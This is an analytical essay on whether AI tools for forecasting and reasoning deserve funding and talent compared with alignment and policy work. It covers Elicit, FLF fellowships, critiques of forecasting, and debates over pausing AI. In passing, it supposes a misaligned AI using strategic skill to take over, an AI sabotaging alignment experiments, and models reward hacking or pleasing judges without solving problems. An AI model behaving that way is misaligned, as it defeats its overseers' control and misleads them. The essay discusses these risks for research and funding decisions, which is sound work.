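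Some researchers want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning directly. A post about a Conceptual Reasoning Index on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that reducing AI risk involves many questions nobody can settle by experiment or proof. It suggests selectively improving the skills needed to answer them, such as reasoning about how to govern and align AI. Epoch AI describes a test of conceptual reasoning built by Redwood Research, in which models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. Their score depends on how closely their ratings match those of experts. The test's dataset is similar to the one Cooper and colleagues made but larger, with 2,140 expert ratings instead of 1,458.

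Such a test could show whether debate is likely to work on these questions. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it recognises errors better than the judge does. If a model rates philosophical arguments no better than a typical official does, officials have little reason to expect its criticism to help.

It is hard to make AI better at epistemic work without also improving its more dangerous abilities. Prompting models to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it helped lead to today's far more capable reasoning models. Similarly, a method that makes AI good at messy arguments about alignment might also make it good at deciding which AI experiments to run next. Redwood accepts this trade-off. It wants AI to become able to do all safety work sooner relative to more dangerous abilities, and says that some general acceleration may be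 unavoidable.

Greater ability also doesn't make a model trustworthy. If AI companies are going to improve their models' conceptual reasoning anyway, a safety donor may do more by funding the test than the improvement, because the test helps people decide how far to trust the models.

### An adviser that recommends stopping

Wei Dai suggests that an AI adviser good enough to warn against an intelligence explosion might also help people arrange a pause, but only if the AI is already aligned. A misaligned AI could use the same strategic skill to take over. Suppose that making an aligned AI better at strategy would do 1 unit of good, and making a misaligned one better would do 4 units of harm. If *a* is the chance that the AI is aligned, the project is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than 4(1 − *a*), which means greater than 80%. Alignment research that raised this chance from 70% to 90% would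 turn the project from a bad idea into a good one. On this route to a pause, epistemic AI depends on alignment at least as much as the reverse.

An aligned adviser might still give poor advice. A commenter on Demski's essay imagines an AI that tells its developers it can't solve alignment and asks them to stop for some years, but thinks this is unlikely with current methods. A company could test for such judgement by describing many fictional AI projects, some much more dangerous than others, and asking the adviser which should stop. To be useful, the adviser would have to distinguish the more dangerous projects from the safer ones rather than say "stop" to all or none of them.

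AI that is better at arguing won't necessarily help campaigners for a pause win, because a company that opposed a pause could use its better models to out-argue them. An AI adviser's recommendation would probably carry more weight if the company had asked for it and promised in advance to publish it.

### What a tool is worth to a field

Suppose a $10 million tool raises the output of a $300 million field by 5% for a year. The extra output is worth $15 million of the field's work, more than the donor would get by spending the $10 million on the field directly. The tool breaks even if it raises output by 3.3% (10/300).

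Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit closer to $1 billion in 2026, and for a field of that size the break-even point is only 1%. This argument gets stronger as alignment gets more money, unlike the argument from neglect.

The calculation assumes that another $10 million would buy as much as the average $10 million already does. If the field has already funded its best projects, the money would buy less. For example, if output grew with the square root of spending, another $10 million would raise output by only about 1.7%, and the tool would be the better use of the money if it raised output by more than that.

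Other assumptions favour the tool. An average gain of 5% could mean that a quarter of researchers use it and get 20% more done, which would be a large effect for new software. The gain also has to last. At $15 million a year, the tool needs eight months to repay its cost, so if a general AI model offers the same help after four months, the donor has bought only $5 million of work. Errors can also cancel much of the benefit. Suppose researchers produce 10% more results, but 7% of all their results are now wrong and nobody notices. Useful output is then 1.10 × 0.93 = 1.023 times what it was, a gain worth $6.9 million. This figure counts wrong results as worthless, but in Demski's scenario a wrong result could be fatal.

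These problems are a reason to build tools for safety researchers rather than general ones. Companies will build general research assistants anyway, but they have much less reason to build one for alignment. McAleese counted 620 people at technical safety organisations in 2025. A company would have to charge each of them about $16,000 to recover $10 million.

General tools also help people make AI more dangerous. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 months away, and a general tool makes both alignment researchers and AI developers 5% faster. Dangerous AI would then arrive in about 19 months, and by then the alignment researchers would have done the same 20 months' worth of work they would have done without the tool. Legislators, whom the tool doesn't speed up, would have about a month less to act. In practice AI development also depends on computing power, so it might speed up by less than 5%, but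 most of the apparent benefit would still disappear.

A tool for safety researchers could avoid much of this by doing something AI developers need less. It might look for signs that an AI sabotaged an alignment experiment, or search earlier studies for evidence against a company's safety case. A forecasting tool for treaty negotiators would have the same advantage.

### Where they still compete

Building even the best of these tools takes people who are also needed for alignment research. If Wentworth is right that builders need research experience, each good builder has to leave research to do it. Suppose five people who had been producing 4% of the field's useful work leave to build the tool. The tool's 5% gain then shrinks to about 0.8%, since 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008. That is worth $2.4 million, far less than the tool costs. Hiring engineers to work closely with a few researchers might avoid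 this, but it risks the misunderstandings Wentworth describes.

The fields also compete for computing power, because a debate requires at least two models to argue and a third party to judge. They compete for attention too, since a minister with one free hour for AI this month has to choose between a forecast and a draft law, unless the briefing for the law includes the forecast.

Tools for the general public mostly don't raise the output of alignment research, so the multiplier doesn't apply to them. A donor who gives $10 million to a public fact-checker instead of to alignment gives up $10 million of alignment work, so the fact-checker's benefits to the public have to be large enough to justify that choice.

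## Who is better placed to build or fund epistemic AI than to do alignment or policy work?

Someone who would make a mediocre alignment researcher may be excellent at building products. Such a person has a comparative advantage in building products, meaning they give up less other work for each product than most people would.

Suppose a product builder can produce either 10 units of epistemic work or 2 units of alignment work in a year, and a researcher can produce either 6 units of epistemic work or 8 of alignment work. The last three columns show the value of their combined output, in units of alignment work, if a unit of epistemic work is worth 0.1, 0.5 or 2 units of alignment work.

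| Who does what | Epistemic units | Alignment units | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder epistemic, researcher alignment | 10 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| Builder alignment, researcher epistemic | 6 | 2 | 2.6 | 5 | 14 |
| Both epistemic | 16 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 | 32 |
| Both alignment | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the builder and the researcher are going to do different jobs, each should do the one that suits them. But the builder should choose epistemic work only if a unit of it is worth more than a fifth of a unit of alignment work, and the researcher only if it is worth more than about 1.33 units. They would therefore do more good if both worked on alignment when a unit of epistemic work is worth 0.1 units of alignment work, and if both did epistemic work when it is worth 2.

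Fit therefore shows who should move into epistemic AI first if the field is worth entering, but not whether it is. Being good at epistemic work isn't enough reason to move. A researcher who could produce 12 units of epistemic work or 24 of alignment would outperform the builder at both, but should still leave the epistemic work to the builder unless a unit of it is worth more than 2 units of alignment.

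Real people also have more than two options. The builder might do little good as an alignment researcher but a lot of good as an engineer or manager at an alignment organisation, or by earning a high salary and donating much of it.

### Builders, researchers, policy specialists and forecasters

Product builders probably have the strongest case for choosing epistemic AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools that closed in February 2026, listed experience building popular apps as relevant, alongside machine learning, decision science and forecasting. Good forecasts and clear trial results often go unused, so a team needs someone who has persuaded busy people to change their routines. As AI does more of the programming, that skill will probably matter more than writing code. Qureshi points out that these projects also need people to run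 operations, study the market and persuade institutions to adopt the tools.

Machine-learning researchers usually give up more by working on epistemic AI, but some projects let them avoid most of that loss. In one test that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund, researchers ask a model to justify an answer, change the factor it cited, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, that factor probably wasn't the real reason for it. This result would be useful both to an official who relies on the model and to an alignment researcher. A researcher who spends the year improving a fact-checker's interface is much closer to the one in the table who gives up 8 units for 6.

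Policy specialists know which decisions are coming and what would change them, so they could spend a few hours a month writing conditional questions for a forecasting team, such as Coefficient Giving's example of what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. Policy work would lose far more if they left it altogether, especially somewhere like France, where Segerie thinks only about five people do this work. Qureshi also suggests joining a government agency or international body and helping it adopt epistemic AI tools later.

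Forecasters give up less by working on epistemic AI, since their skill is of little direct use in interpretability research. But AI now roughly matches the best of them on short-term questions, so one more human forecast adds little. They can still write better questions, find flaws in an AI's reasoning and work on conditional forecasts, where AI seems weaker. They could also record how they reach their conclusions, which would give developers more to train on than final probabilities. Their best alternative may be governance rather than alignment, because regulators and AI companies need people who can assess risks.

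### How many people can the field use?

Forethought argues that tool-builders, unlike people in politics, can work in parallel. This is true of building tools but less true of getting them used. Suppose each of ten teams has an independent 20% chance of making a forecasting tool that AI companies adopt, and one such tool is enough. Five teams give a 67% chance of success and ten give 89%, so the second five add only about a third as much as the first five. Teams that build different tools for different users avoid much of this problem.

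The field also has few organisations to work for. MacAskill compares these neglected areas to work on AI takeover or biological risks in about 2014, when hardly any organisations could take people on. A programme for 30 fellows a year would need ten years to bring in 300 people, roughly the number 80,000 Hours wants, even if none of them left. A founder who can hire ten others is therefore worth much more to the field than another good applicant.

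Qureshi recommends the work to people who handle ambiguity well, are entrepreneurial and are good at choosing projects. It is hard to judge one's own skill at choosing projects, and she advises people to get to know others in AI safety and discuss specific ideas with them first. Someone who isn't ready could practise by founding any harmless company, or learn about a field where the tools might matter, such as diplomacy.

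One reader of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay thinks about 5% of people working on existential risk should make AI tools a significant focus, rather than 30%. The reader expects companies to build most epistemic tools anyway, because politicians and business leaders would want better predictions. The reader thinks people who care about safety should mainly help automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy. They have done much of the work on these subjects, so they have drafts and meeting notes that an AI could learn from, and they can tell it which of its ideas are good, while other people can design the interfaces.

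One of the essay's writers replied that the same argument applies to automated safety research, since whoever is winning the race has an obvious interest in making AI safe. Useful training data could also come from careful thinkers in other fields, and from international negotiations, which safety researchers have no special knowledge of.

The reader's advice is good for experienced alignment researchers, whose judgement is scarce and hard to replace, but less so for product builders, who can't supply it. The reader also admits that collecting old drafts wouldn't take much time, so this part doesn't need many people.

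### What kind of funder does it suit?

Donors have comparative advantages too. Suppose a donor who used to run a software company can pick epistemic AI projects that do twice as much good per dollar as the average one, but can only pick average alignment projects. Epistemic AI is then the better choice for this donor if the average epistemic AI project does more than half as much good per dollar as the average alignment project.

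Donors without technical knowledge may also find forecasting easier to judge. They can score a team's forecasts within months, though the scores won't show whether anyone important uses them. They usually have to rely on an expert to judge an alignment project. In policy, they can see whether a law passed, but it is hard to tell whose work made the difference.

Some epistemic tools can also earn money. Elicit, an AI research assistant, is the best-documented case. It began at Ought, a non-profit that wanted to automate open-ended reasoning. At first it was a forecasting tool that helped people turn their beliefs into probability distributions, track them over time and work on forecasts together. Later it became mainly a tool for finding and summarising scientific papers.

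Ought saw this as a way of doing alignment research, with a real product to inform the work and test its ideas. When someone asked Ought why that was better than working directly on alignment, the answer in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies* began by recommending a portfolio of teams taking different approaches. That is a reasonable case for having one such team, but it doesn't show how many there should be.

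In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to make money. According to Ought (2023), an independent board decided to sell Elicit's intellectual property. The board members were Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the essay recommending 30%. Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. Ought kept a stake in it and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it may resume its work if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

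Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding and reported more than 200,000 users a month, including researchers at OpenAI. The 2023 announcements don't include the amount donors had already spent on Ought, so a funder can't use them to work out what it cost to reach that stage.

Elicit is still in business. In 2026 it advertises searches of more than 138 million papers and says over 5 million researchers trust it. The researcher count can't be compared with the monthly figure from 2023 to measure Elicit's growth. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes a feature launched on 30 September that repeats a piece of research every day or week. The main example is a weekly update on CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells to treat diseases such as cancer.

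Outside evidence on Elicit's quality is mixed. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which summarises research on such tools, reports that Elicit had higher precision than the searches behind completed reviews (more of the papers it found were relevant) but lower sensitivity (it missed more of the relevant papers). Its results can therefore look excellent to a user who never sees the missed papers, one of which might contain the best evidence against a company's safety case. The wiki also reports that Elicit's results varied when people repeated a search, and that people still need to check the data it extracts.

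Elicit now has competitors. The publisher Elsevier sells a research assistant called LeapSpace, which draws on the full text of more than 23 million articles and books, according to *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*. Undermind, which makes another research assistant, reports more than 1,000 users at the drug company GSK. Even without Ought, companies would probably have built something like Elicit, though perhaps later.

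Revenue makes a project cheaper for donors, but often less of the work depends on their money. Suppose donors pay $1 million a year for two years to start a tool, which then supports itself for eight more. The tool runs for ten years on $2 million of donations, while a campaign of the same size would cost donors $10 million over the same period. But if a company would have built the same tool two years later anyway, the donations added only two years of the tool, at the same $1 million a year as the campaign.

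Customers also influence what a company builds. Elicit's mission is still to improve reasoning, and alignment researchers can use it, but drug companies have far more money to spend on it than treaty negotiators do. Elicit's history is good evidence that donors can start a popular epistemic tool and hand it over to investors, but weak evidence that doing so lowers the risk from AI.

In its call, Coefficient Giving preferred non-profits and set a higher bar for companies. It expected AI companies to fix obvious problems, such as invented court cases, because those put customers off. It wanted to fund work on subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. That division of labour seems sensible, but a project chosen because nobody will pay for it may need donations for as long as it lasts.

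### What small grants can buy

The FLF fellowship cost much less than Elicit. If the 30 fellows produced about 25 projects, the stipends came to roughly $30,000 to $60,000 per project. Staff, office space and other support cost extra. The fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and fellows worked on pilot projects in coordination as well as epistemics. They could get help from experts and use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*.

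Someone answering for FLF in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter wrote that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support. If "several" means five, the stipends cost $150,000 to $300,000 per continuing project. That would be cheap if even one of them changed an important decision, but the fact that a project continues is weak evidence that it is useful when the original funder is still paying for it. The same person said FLF was considering more fellowships but was uncertain about them.

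In 2026 FLF also ran a prize competition, announced in *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs*, for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of evidence that other people can check and extend. Entrants had to show how their method would handle the questions of where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. By 1 October it had announced more than $200,000 in awards and said it was still investing in the area.

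Epistemic tools can be hard to judge once they go beyond forecasting. On the origin of COVID-19, six analyses of the same evidence reached probabilities that spanned 23 orders of magnitude, so judges have no agreed answer to check against. FLF instead asked whether a method would help someone reason better, work on other topics, improve as AI improves, and let people build on each other's work. A donor who can't assess those things would need expert judges, just as in alignment.

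FLF has one advantage in judging the tools because it hopes to use them to set its own strategy, so it can test whether they help with a real funding decision. A foundation that funds both alignment and epistemic AI could likewise test a forecasting tool on its own grant decisions before asking a minister to trust it.

Prizes suit a funder who doesn't know who the best builders are, because the funder pays only for finished work. But entrants bear the risk, so prizes favour people with savings or another job. FLF partly made up for this by offering early feedback, and it estimated a 75% chance that anyone who won $50,000 would also get an offer of paid follow-up work.

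Small grants can also reach people whom a large foundation might miss. The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* includes a data scientist in venture investing who built a news monitor that shows opposing views side by side. Another grant went to an Oxford doctoral student for a training method that exposes signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. That is alignment research by most definitions, so a truth-seeking programme can also help people enter alignment.

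EA Funds makes a broader case for small grants, arguing that big donors can write large cheques to established organisations only because someone wrote the small cheques that got them started. The argument applies equally to alignment, governance and epistemic AI. But $100,000 achieves more where a few people can build a prototype in three months. It would cover two to four FLF stipends, or about five weeks' pay for a researcher earning $1 million a year at an AI company. Alignment non-profits pay less, so the real gap is smaller. In policy, the same money might support one campaigner for much of a year, and judging by the Canadian hearings, one campaigner can sometimes achieve a lot.

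Large foundations have trouble making grants as small as $300,000. If a grantmaker can investigate 20 projects a year, they would give away only $6 million in grants of that size, and a foundation giving away $1 billion a year this way would need about 167 grantmakers. Such a foundation would do better to give several million dollars to an organisation like FLF, which can find the projects itself. A wealthy individual who knows many good builders could make the small grants directly.

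Relying on one large donor is risky for founders. Coefficient Giving originally planned to spend $8–10 million on its call for proposals, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. That total is at least five times what FLF spent on stipends, although Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of the projects to focus directly on catastrophic risks. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

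The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. A team that applies there probably has to compete with other work on AI risk, so it needs to show more than that it is the best forecasting project. Its founders must also be able to go without a salary for a while, which rules out some people who would otherwise be an excellent fit.

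## Is epistemic AI a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic risk?

Enjoying a kind of work often makes people well suited to it, and many people who worry about AI enjoy forecasting, arguing and building software. Some critics think enjoyment explains too much of what the AI safety community does. They might argue against epistemic AI by describing someone who fears an AI catastrophe and could spend the year asking legislators to ban the most dangerous systems. That would mean hundreds of cold emails and some awkward conversations with friends at AI companies. Instead, this person builds a forecasting tool. No company objects, the users are friendly, and the accuracy scores improve every few months. After three years, the builder has a salary, a reputation and ten employees that all depend on forecasting being important, but the danger of a catastrophe hasn't fallen.

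The accusation that epistemic AI is a comfortable substitute combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. They are that epistemic AI threatens nobody powerful, that its builders measure users and accuracy instead of risk, that it draws people away from harder work, and that the people working on epistemic AI can no longer judge it fairly.

### Who makes the accusation

Alfour makes the broadest version of this argument, but doesn't mention epistemic AI. Alfour argues that for a decade the AI safety community has kept finding respectable alternatives to telling politicians and the public plainly about the risk of extinction. These include tests of what AI models can do, interpretability research, safety jobs at AI companies, and think tanks that rarely mention extinction to policymakers. Each is defensible on its own, so the people who choose it don't feel that they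 are avoiding anything. Alfour calls this pattern "the Spectre" and says that ControlAI has experienced it first-hand, having started with short campaigns on topics such as deepfakes to get funding.

The closest criticism of an epistemic tool is *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. The critic estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting, and argues that they can't point to anything like the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a charity that hands out mosquito nets. The critic calls forecasting a trap because it is a game that feels like work. Unlike someone playing a board game, who knows it is only a hobby, a forecaster who moves a market on an AI question from 57% to 53% can believe they have improved the world's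 understanding.

This testimony deserves some extra weight because the critic would gain status if forecasting mattered. But the critic mainly targets human forecasters and betting sites. An AI forecast that costs $8 takes very little human time, so the complaint about wasted years applies less to AI. The critic's other main complaint, that enthusiasts start with a tool and then look for a problem, applies equally to AI tools.

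Michael Dickens, who argues for pausing AI, makes a milder request in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. He asks people who work on the problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded to argue that research is the right response, rather than assume it, and to say what they would do if time is short or the research gets nowhere. It would be fair to ask the same of people who build epistemic tools.

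### Work that no company opposes

80,000 Hours counts the lack of opposition to epistemic AI as an advantage. Qureshi expects people who build these tools to face less pushback than people who try to slow AI down, because the tools don't delay AI's benefits or threaten a powerful company's profits. Critics could agree but see this as a weakness, because companies would have a reason to resist a tool that was likely to make them postpone their models.

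Companies will welcome help avoiding mistakes they don't want to make, such as choosing the worse of two monitoring methods. Preventing those mistakes can lower the risk, and security work is often welcome for the same reason. But a tool that every company welcomes probably won't do much about the race between them. A funder could ask of each project whether any company would object if it worked perfectly. Some company would object to a public record of broken safety promises, but not to most research assistants. The accusation of avoidance is more plausible if a funder supports only tools that no company would object to.

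Qureshi also points out that people can build tools while others try to slow AI down. This is a good reply where political work is blocked, or where the builder would be bad at it. But people can be wrong about whether political work is blocked. According to Alfour, many experts warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or of binding rules on superintelligence. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign. The House of Lords held two debates on these subjects in January 2026.

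A commenter on Alfour's essay finds this unimpressive because only about 35 of the 112 were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The commenter looked up five of those MPs at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Thirty-three MPs signed a separate parliamentary motion, so 35 may not be hard to get. These are good reasons to doubt that a law will follow, but the experts' warning still looks wrong. Anyone who builds tools because they believe "politicians won't listen" could test that belief by requesting meetings with ten politicians.

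The one speech the commenter found also drew heavily on experiments in which Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found AI models behaving in worrying ways. The campaign therefore benefited from the kind of technical work that Alfour calls avoidance. Another commenter adds that without such work, AI companies could say that much remains untried and that nobody knows whether AI is dangerous. Campaigners can instead point to what researchers have tried and the dangers they have found.

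Alfour tells readers whose first reaction is that a signature isn't a regulation to consider why they reacted that way. That may be useful advice for an individual, but as an argument it treats disagreement as a symptom, so no objection can count against the theory.

### Suspicious convergence

Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* offers a more careful way to argue from motives. It gives the hypothetical example of Oliver, an opera lover who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

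The best option for one goal is rarely the best for another, even when the two goals usually go together. By one comparison, switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution by a factor of about 15 but carbon emissions by a factor of only about 2. Someone who cared only about air pollution would therefore choose different projects from someone who cared only about the climate, although both would want less coal. Similarly, if someone loved forecasting contests before worrying about AI, it would be a surprising coincidence if forecasting were also the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

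An invented example shows how much such a coincidence should lower our trust. Suppose there is a 10% chance that forecasting is the best use of safety resources. Half of forecasters are unbiased and recommend it if and only if it is best. The other half are biased and recommend it 80% of the time, whether or not it is best. In 1,000 such cases, each with one randomly chosen forecaster, the unbiased forecasters would recommend forecasting 50 times and be right every time. The biased ones would recommend it 400 times and be right 40 times. So 90 of the 450 recommendations, or 20%, would be correct.

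A forecaster's recommendation should therefore double our estimate in this example, from 10% to 20%, even though most of the people who make it are biased. Lewis likewise argues that Oliver could be both biased and right, so his friend should discount Oliver's opinion but still consider his reasons.

One way Lewis suggests to detect bias is to compare people who liked the opera before they heard the arguments about human welfare with people who heard the arguments first. For epistemic AI, researchers could ask people in AI safety what interested them first, then see whether former forecasters rate forecasting tools much more highly than former biologists do. A gap wouldn't prove bias, because former forecasters may also know more about forecasting, but finding no gap would be evidence against it.

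Another check is whether people's projects change when their goal does. Someone who was building a fact-checker to improve public debate, and now wants to prevent an AI takeover, should probably build something else, such as a tool that checks AI companies' safety reports. If they keep the old project and only change the goal stated in their grant application, we should be more suspicious.

Convergence is also less suspicious when the claim is weaker. It would be odd if epistemic AI were the best option for every purpose, but not if it were fairly good for several. Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours, asks for only a few hundred more people to work in the field and allows that other work may do more good. 80,000 Hours therefore warrants less suspicion than a tool-builder who calls the field decisive.

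Alignment research is open to the same suspicion, because some AI companies pay well for it. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accuses a significant part of that community of defending the biggest AI companies because its members profit from those companies or have trained to work at them. The commenter points out that few effective altruists start synthetic virology companies to contain viruses better than their competitors. This is harsher than any criticism of epistemic AI quoted here, and people who build epistemic AI are less likely to own shares in the company they worry about. Campaigners have interests too, since they have organisations to fund and reputations to protect.

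An accusation that applies to every field doesn't help a donor choose among them. But it is a reason to pay more attention to people who argue against their own interests, as the former top forecaster did.

### Measuring users instead of risk

It is easier to show that builders measure the wrong things. In the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says it has targets for how often prominent publications cite its work, but a citation in *The Economist* doesn't make anyone safer. Other fields also rely on indirect measures. Alfour reports the number of briefings and supporters, and alignment researchers report test scores. Every field needs a substitute measure because nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen. These measures should be judged by how close they are to a decision that lowers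 the risk.

The institute sometimes has more direct evidence of its influence than citations. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute's chief executive describes a tournament whose participants predicted that AI models would soon get nearly perfect scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings helped prompt its call for better benchmarks, and the published call cites the tournament. This is good evidence that forecasting helped redirect grant money, but not that it reduced risk.

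Influence can also be harmful. A commenter there notes that the superforecasters in that tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1%, and considers this absurdly low. If an AI company relied on such estimates, the institute's advice could have made its safety policy worse. The chief executive replies that the work with companies has mostly concerned AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That is somewhat reassuring, although both groups could be wrong. Measuring success by the number of companies advised would not distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice.

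The chief executive admits that forecasting research has had far less impact than hoped, and that much of the evidence for its influence is confidential. Someone who works on a similar platform for social science suggests that people could partly solve this by pooling their private examples, estimating the effects together and describing them to an outsider. This person knows of organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year, but expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. An outside reviewer could identify the few that do without publishing confidential information.

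80,000 Hours had a related difficulty ranking remedies alongside the dangers they are supposed to reduce. Its list of pressing problems used to include improving institutional decision-making, which means helping governments and other organisations make better choices. In 2025 it removed that entry, along with building effective altruism and research on global priorities. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains that all three are ways of getting better at solving other problems, so it was hard to know where to rank them, and including them caused confusion and repetition. That differs from the reason critics might infer, which is that broad work on judgement had failed. 80,000 Hours kept the articles online, said such work is still very valuable, and pointed out that its own strategy is of the same kind.

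The removal is therefore poor evidence for either side, especially since the list now includes AI-enhanced decision-making. The US intelligence agencies' prediction market is a much better precedent for critics, because it ran for ten years and very few finished reports cited it.

### Could this work make a pause harder?

Wei Dai raises a different worry in a comment on MacAskill's 2025 proposal to send more people into eleven neglected areas. Dai thinks people probably can't solve all the problems on MacAskill's list without pausing AI development for decades. For example, protecting people from AI persuasion may require a much better understanding of how philosophical reasoning works, and philosophers have made slow progress on similar questions. If effective altruists build a movement around these problems without admitting early on that a pause is probably necessary, its members' identities,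 incomes and status will come to depend on having good solutions. Those members may then make it harder to agree on a pause.

Dai is writing about all the neglected areas, including AI for better reasoning. The objection could hold even if people have good motives, because they can overrate their own ideas while trying hard to help.

MacAskill replies that Dai should ask how much good a given effort would do, rather than whether people can solve a problem or reduce it to an acceptable level. He also favours slowing AI down, but expects most of the benefit to come early in a slowdown. If every doubling of the time available is worth the same amount, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He thinks the benefits may fall off even faster. He also sees ways to make progress without a slowdown, such as preparing AI to work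 on these problems months earlier and getting decision-makers to listen to the results.

Dai answers that the worry about overconfidence doesn't depend on how the benefits of a pause change with its length, but also disagrees with MacAskill about how they change. One reason is that people may have to solve several problems at once. Dai gives a formula in which the chance of solving one problem is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). If *x* is the length of the pause in years, the chance of success is 50% with no pause, and each extra decade halves the chance of failure. The chance of solving four independent problems is the chance of solving one, raised to the fourth power.

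| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first, but with four it adds slightly more (27 percentage points instead of 25). Going from six months to a year adds only about one point. If Dai's formula is right, campaigners should prefer the extra decade unless they are about 28 times as likely to win the extra six months. MacAskill could still be right in practice, because a pause of decades may be that much harder to get than a short one. The formula assumes that solving only three of the four problems is worth nothing. If a partial solution preserves much of the value, MacAskill's way of counting is better.

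Dai gives two other reasons why a long pause could be worth more than MacAskill expects. If technology for enhancing human intelligence arrives, each new generation might be more intelligent and so solve the problems faster. Humanity might also reach a point where it understands the situation well enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, and the last bit of progress towards that point would be enormously valuable. Dai also doubts MacAskill's plan to use AI on these problems, because AI may learn to satisfy human judges more easily than it learns to solve the problems.

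Dai still sees value in epistemic AI. When another commenter asked what would help most if there were no pause, Dai said that people are terrible at strategy and that good strategic advice from AI would help a lot. Someone could share Dai's worry and still build an AI adviser, as long as they didn't present it as a reason to do without a pause.

There is a little evidence on whether people in these fields turn against a pause. MacAskill wants to slow AI down. A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* who thinks about post-alignment problems also wants to prepare for a pause, but would wait to start it until AI can greatly speed up work on those problems. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, whose incomes depend on AI far more directly, have asked the US government to support tools for slowing down automated AI research. These examples suggest that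 a job doesn't determine a person's views, but Dai is concerned about what happens after years in the field. Researchers could ask new entrants whether they support a pause, then ask them again three years later.

### Where the people and money would otherwise have gone

Epistemic AI is a substitute for direct safety work only if some of its people or money would otherwise have gone to that work. Suppose a fellowship takes on 30 people for a year, and each person's year is worth 0.3 years of direct safety work, for a total of nine years. The net gain is three years if six of them would otherwise have done direct safety work, but there is a net loss of six years if 15 would have. The fellowship breaks even when the share of people it diverts equals the relative value of their work, in this case 30%.

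*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* raised this concern about a forecasting contest in 2022, suggesting that the contest could make people less effective. One forecaster disagreed, saying that forecasting improved their understanding of the world and that an estimate of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. Neither had data on what the contestants would have done instead of forecasting.

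Some forecasters report spending too much time on forecasting. In a discussion of *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, one says they were somewhat addicted to Metaculus and later to Manifold, and found leaderboards much more compelling than normal work. But they think the time may mostly have replaced something worse, such as social media. If so, the hours were a poor use of leisure but took very little away from alignment research. The same could be true of many of the person-years that the former top forecaster complains about.

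Forecasting can also lead to other safety work. Joel Becker, another former number one on Manifold, joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and studied how much AI speeds up people's work. Lifland went from forecasting to helping write *AI 2027*. These are hand-picked successes, so they show that some forecasters move on to other safety work, but not how often people get stuck in forecasting.

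A commenter on Alfour's essay asks about people who would be unhappy doing political outreach and slightly worse at it than their colleagues. If such a person would leave AI safety rather than campaign, a job in epistemic AI doesn't reduce the number of campaigners, but it does if they would have become a reasonably good campaigner after a few difficult months.

Training programmes already collect some of the data needed to measure this. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie mentions an assessment of 340 alumni, which found that about 186 (55%) now work in AI safety. Measuring the training's effect would require a comparison group, because many of them might have found such jobs without it. An epistemic AI fellowship with twice as many good applicants as places could choose fellows by lottery and follow both the fellows and the unsuccessful applicants. If 40% of the unsuccessful applicants were doing direct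 safety work a year later, compared with 15% of the fellows, the fellowship would have diverted about a quarter of its intake from that work, at least for that year.

If epistemic AI diverts grants from reducing catastrophic risk, the amount looks small. By one rough guess, donors focused on AI and the long-term future spend $10 million a year on forecasting, including projects such as METR that many people wouldn't call forecasting. Moving all of it to alignment would add about 1% to the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Diverting people may be a bigger concern than diverting money, because a good founder is harder to replace than $1 million.

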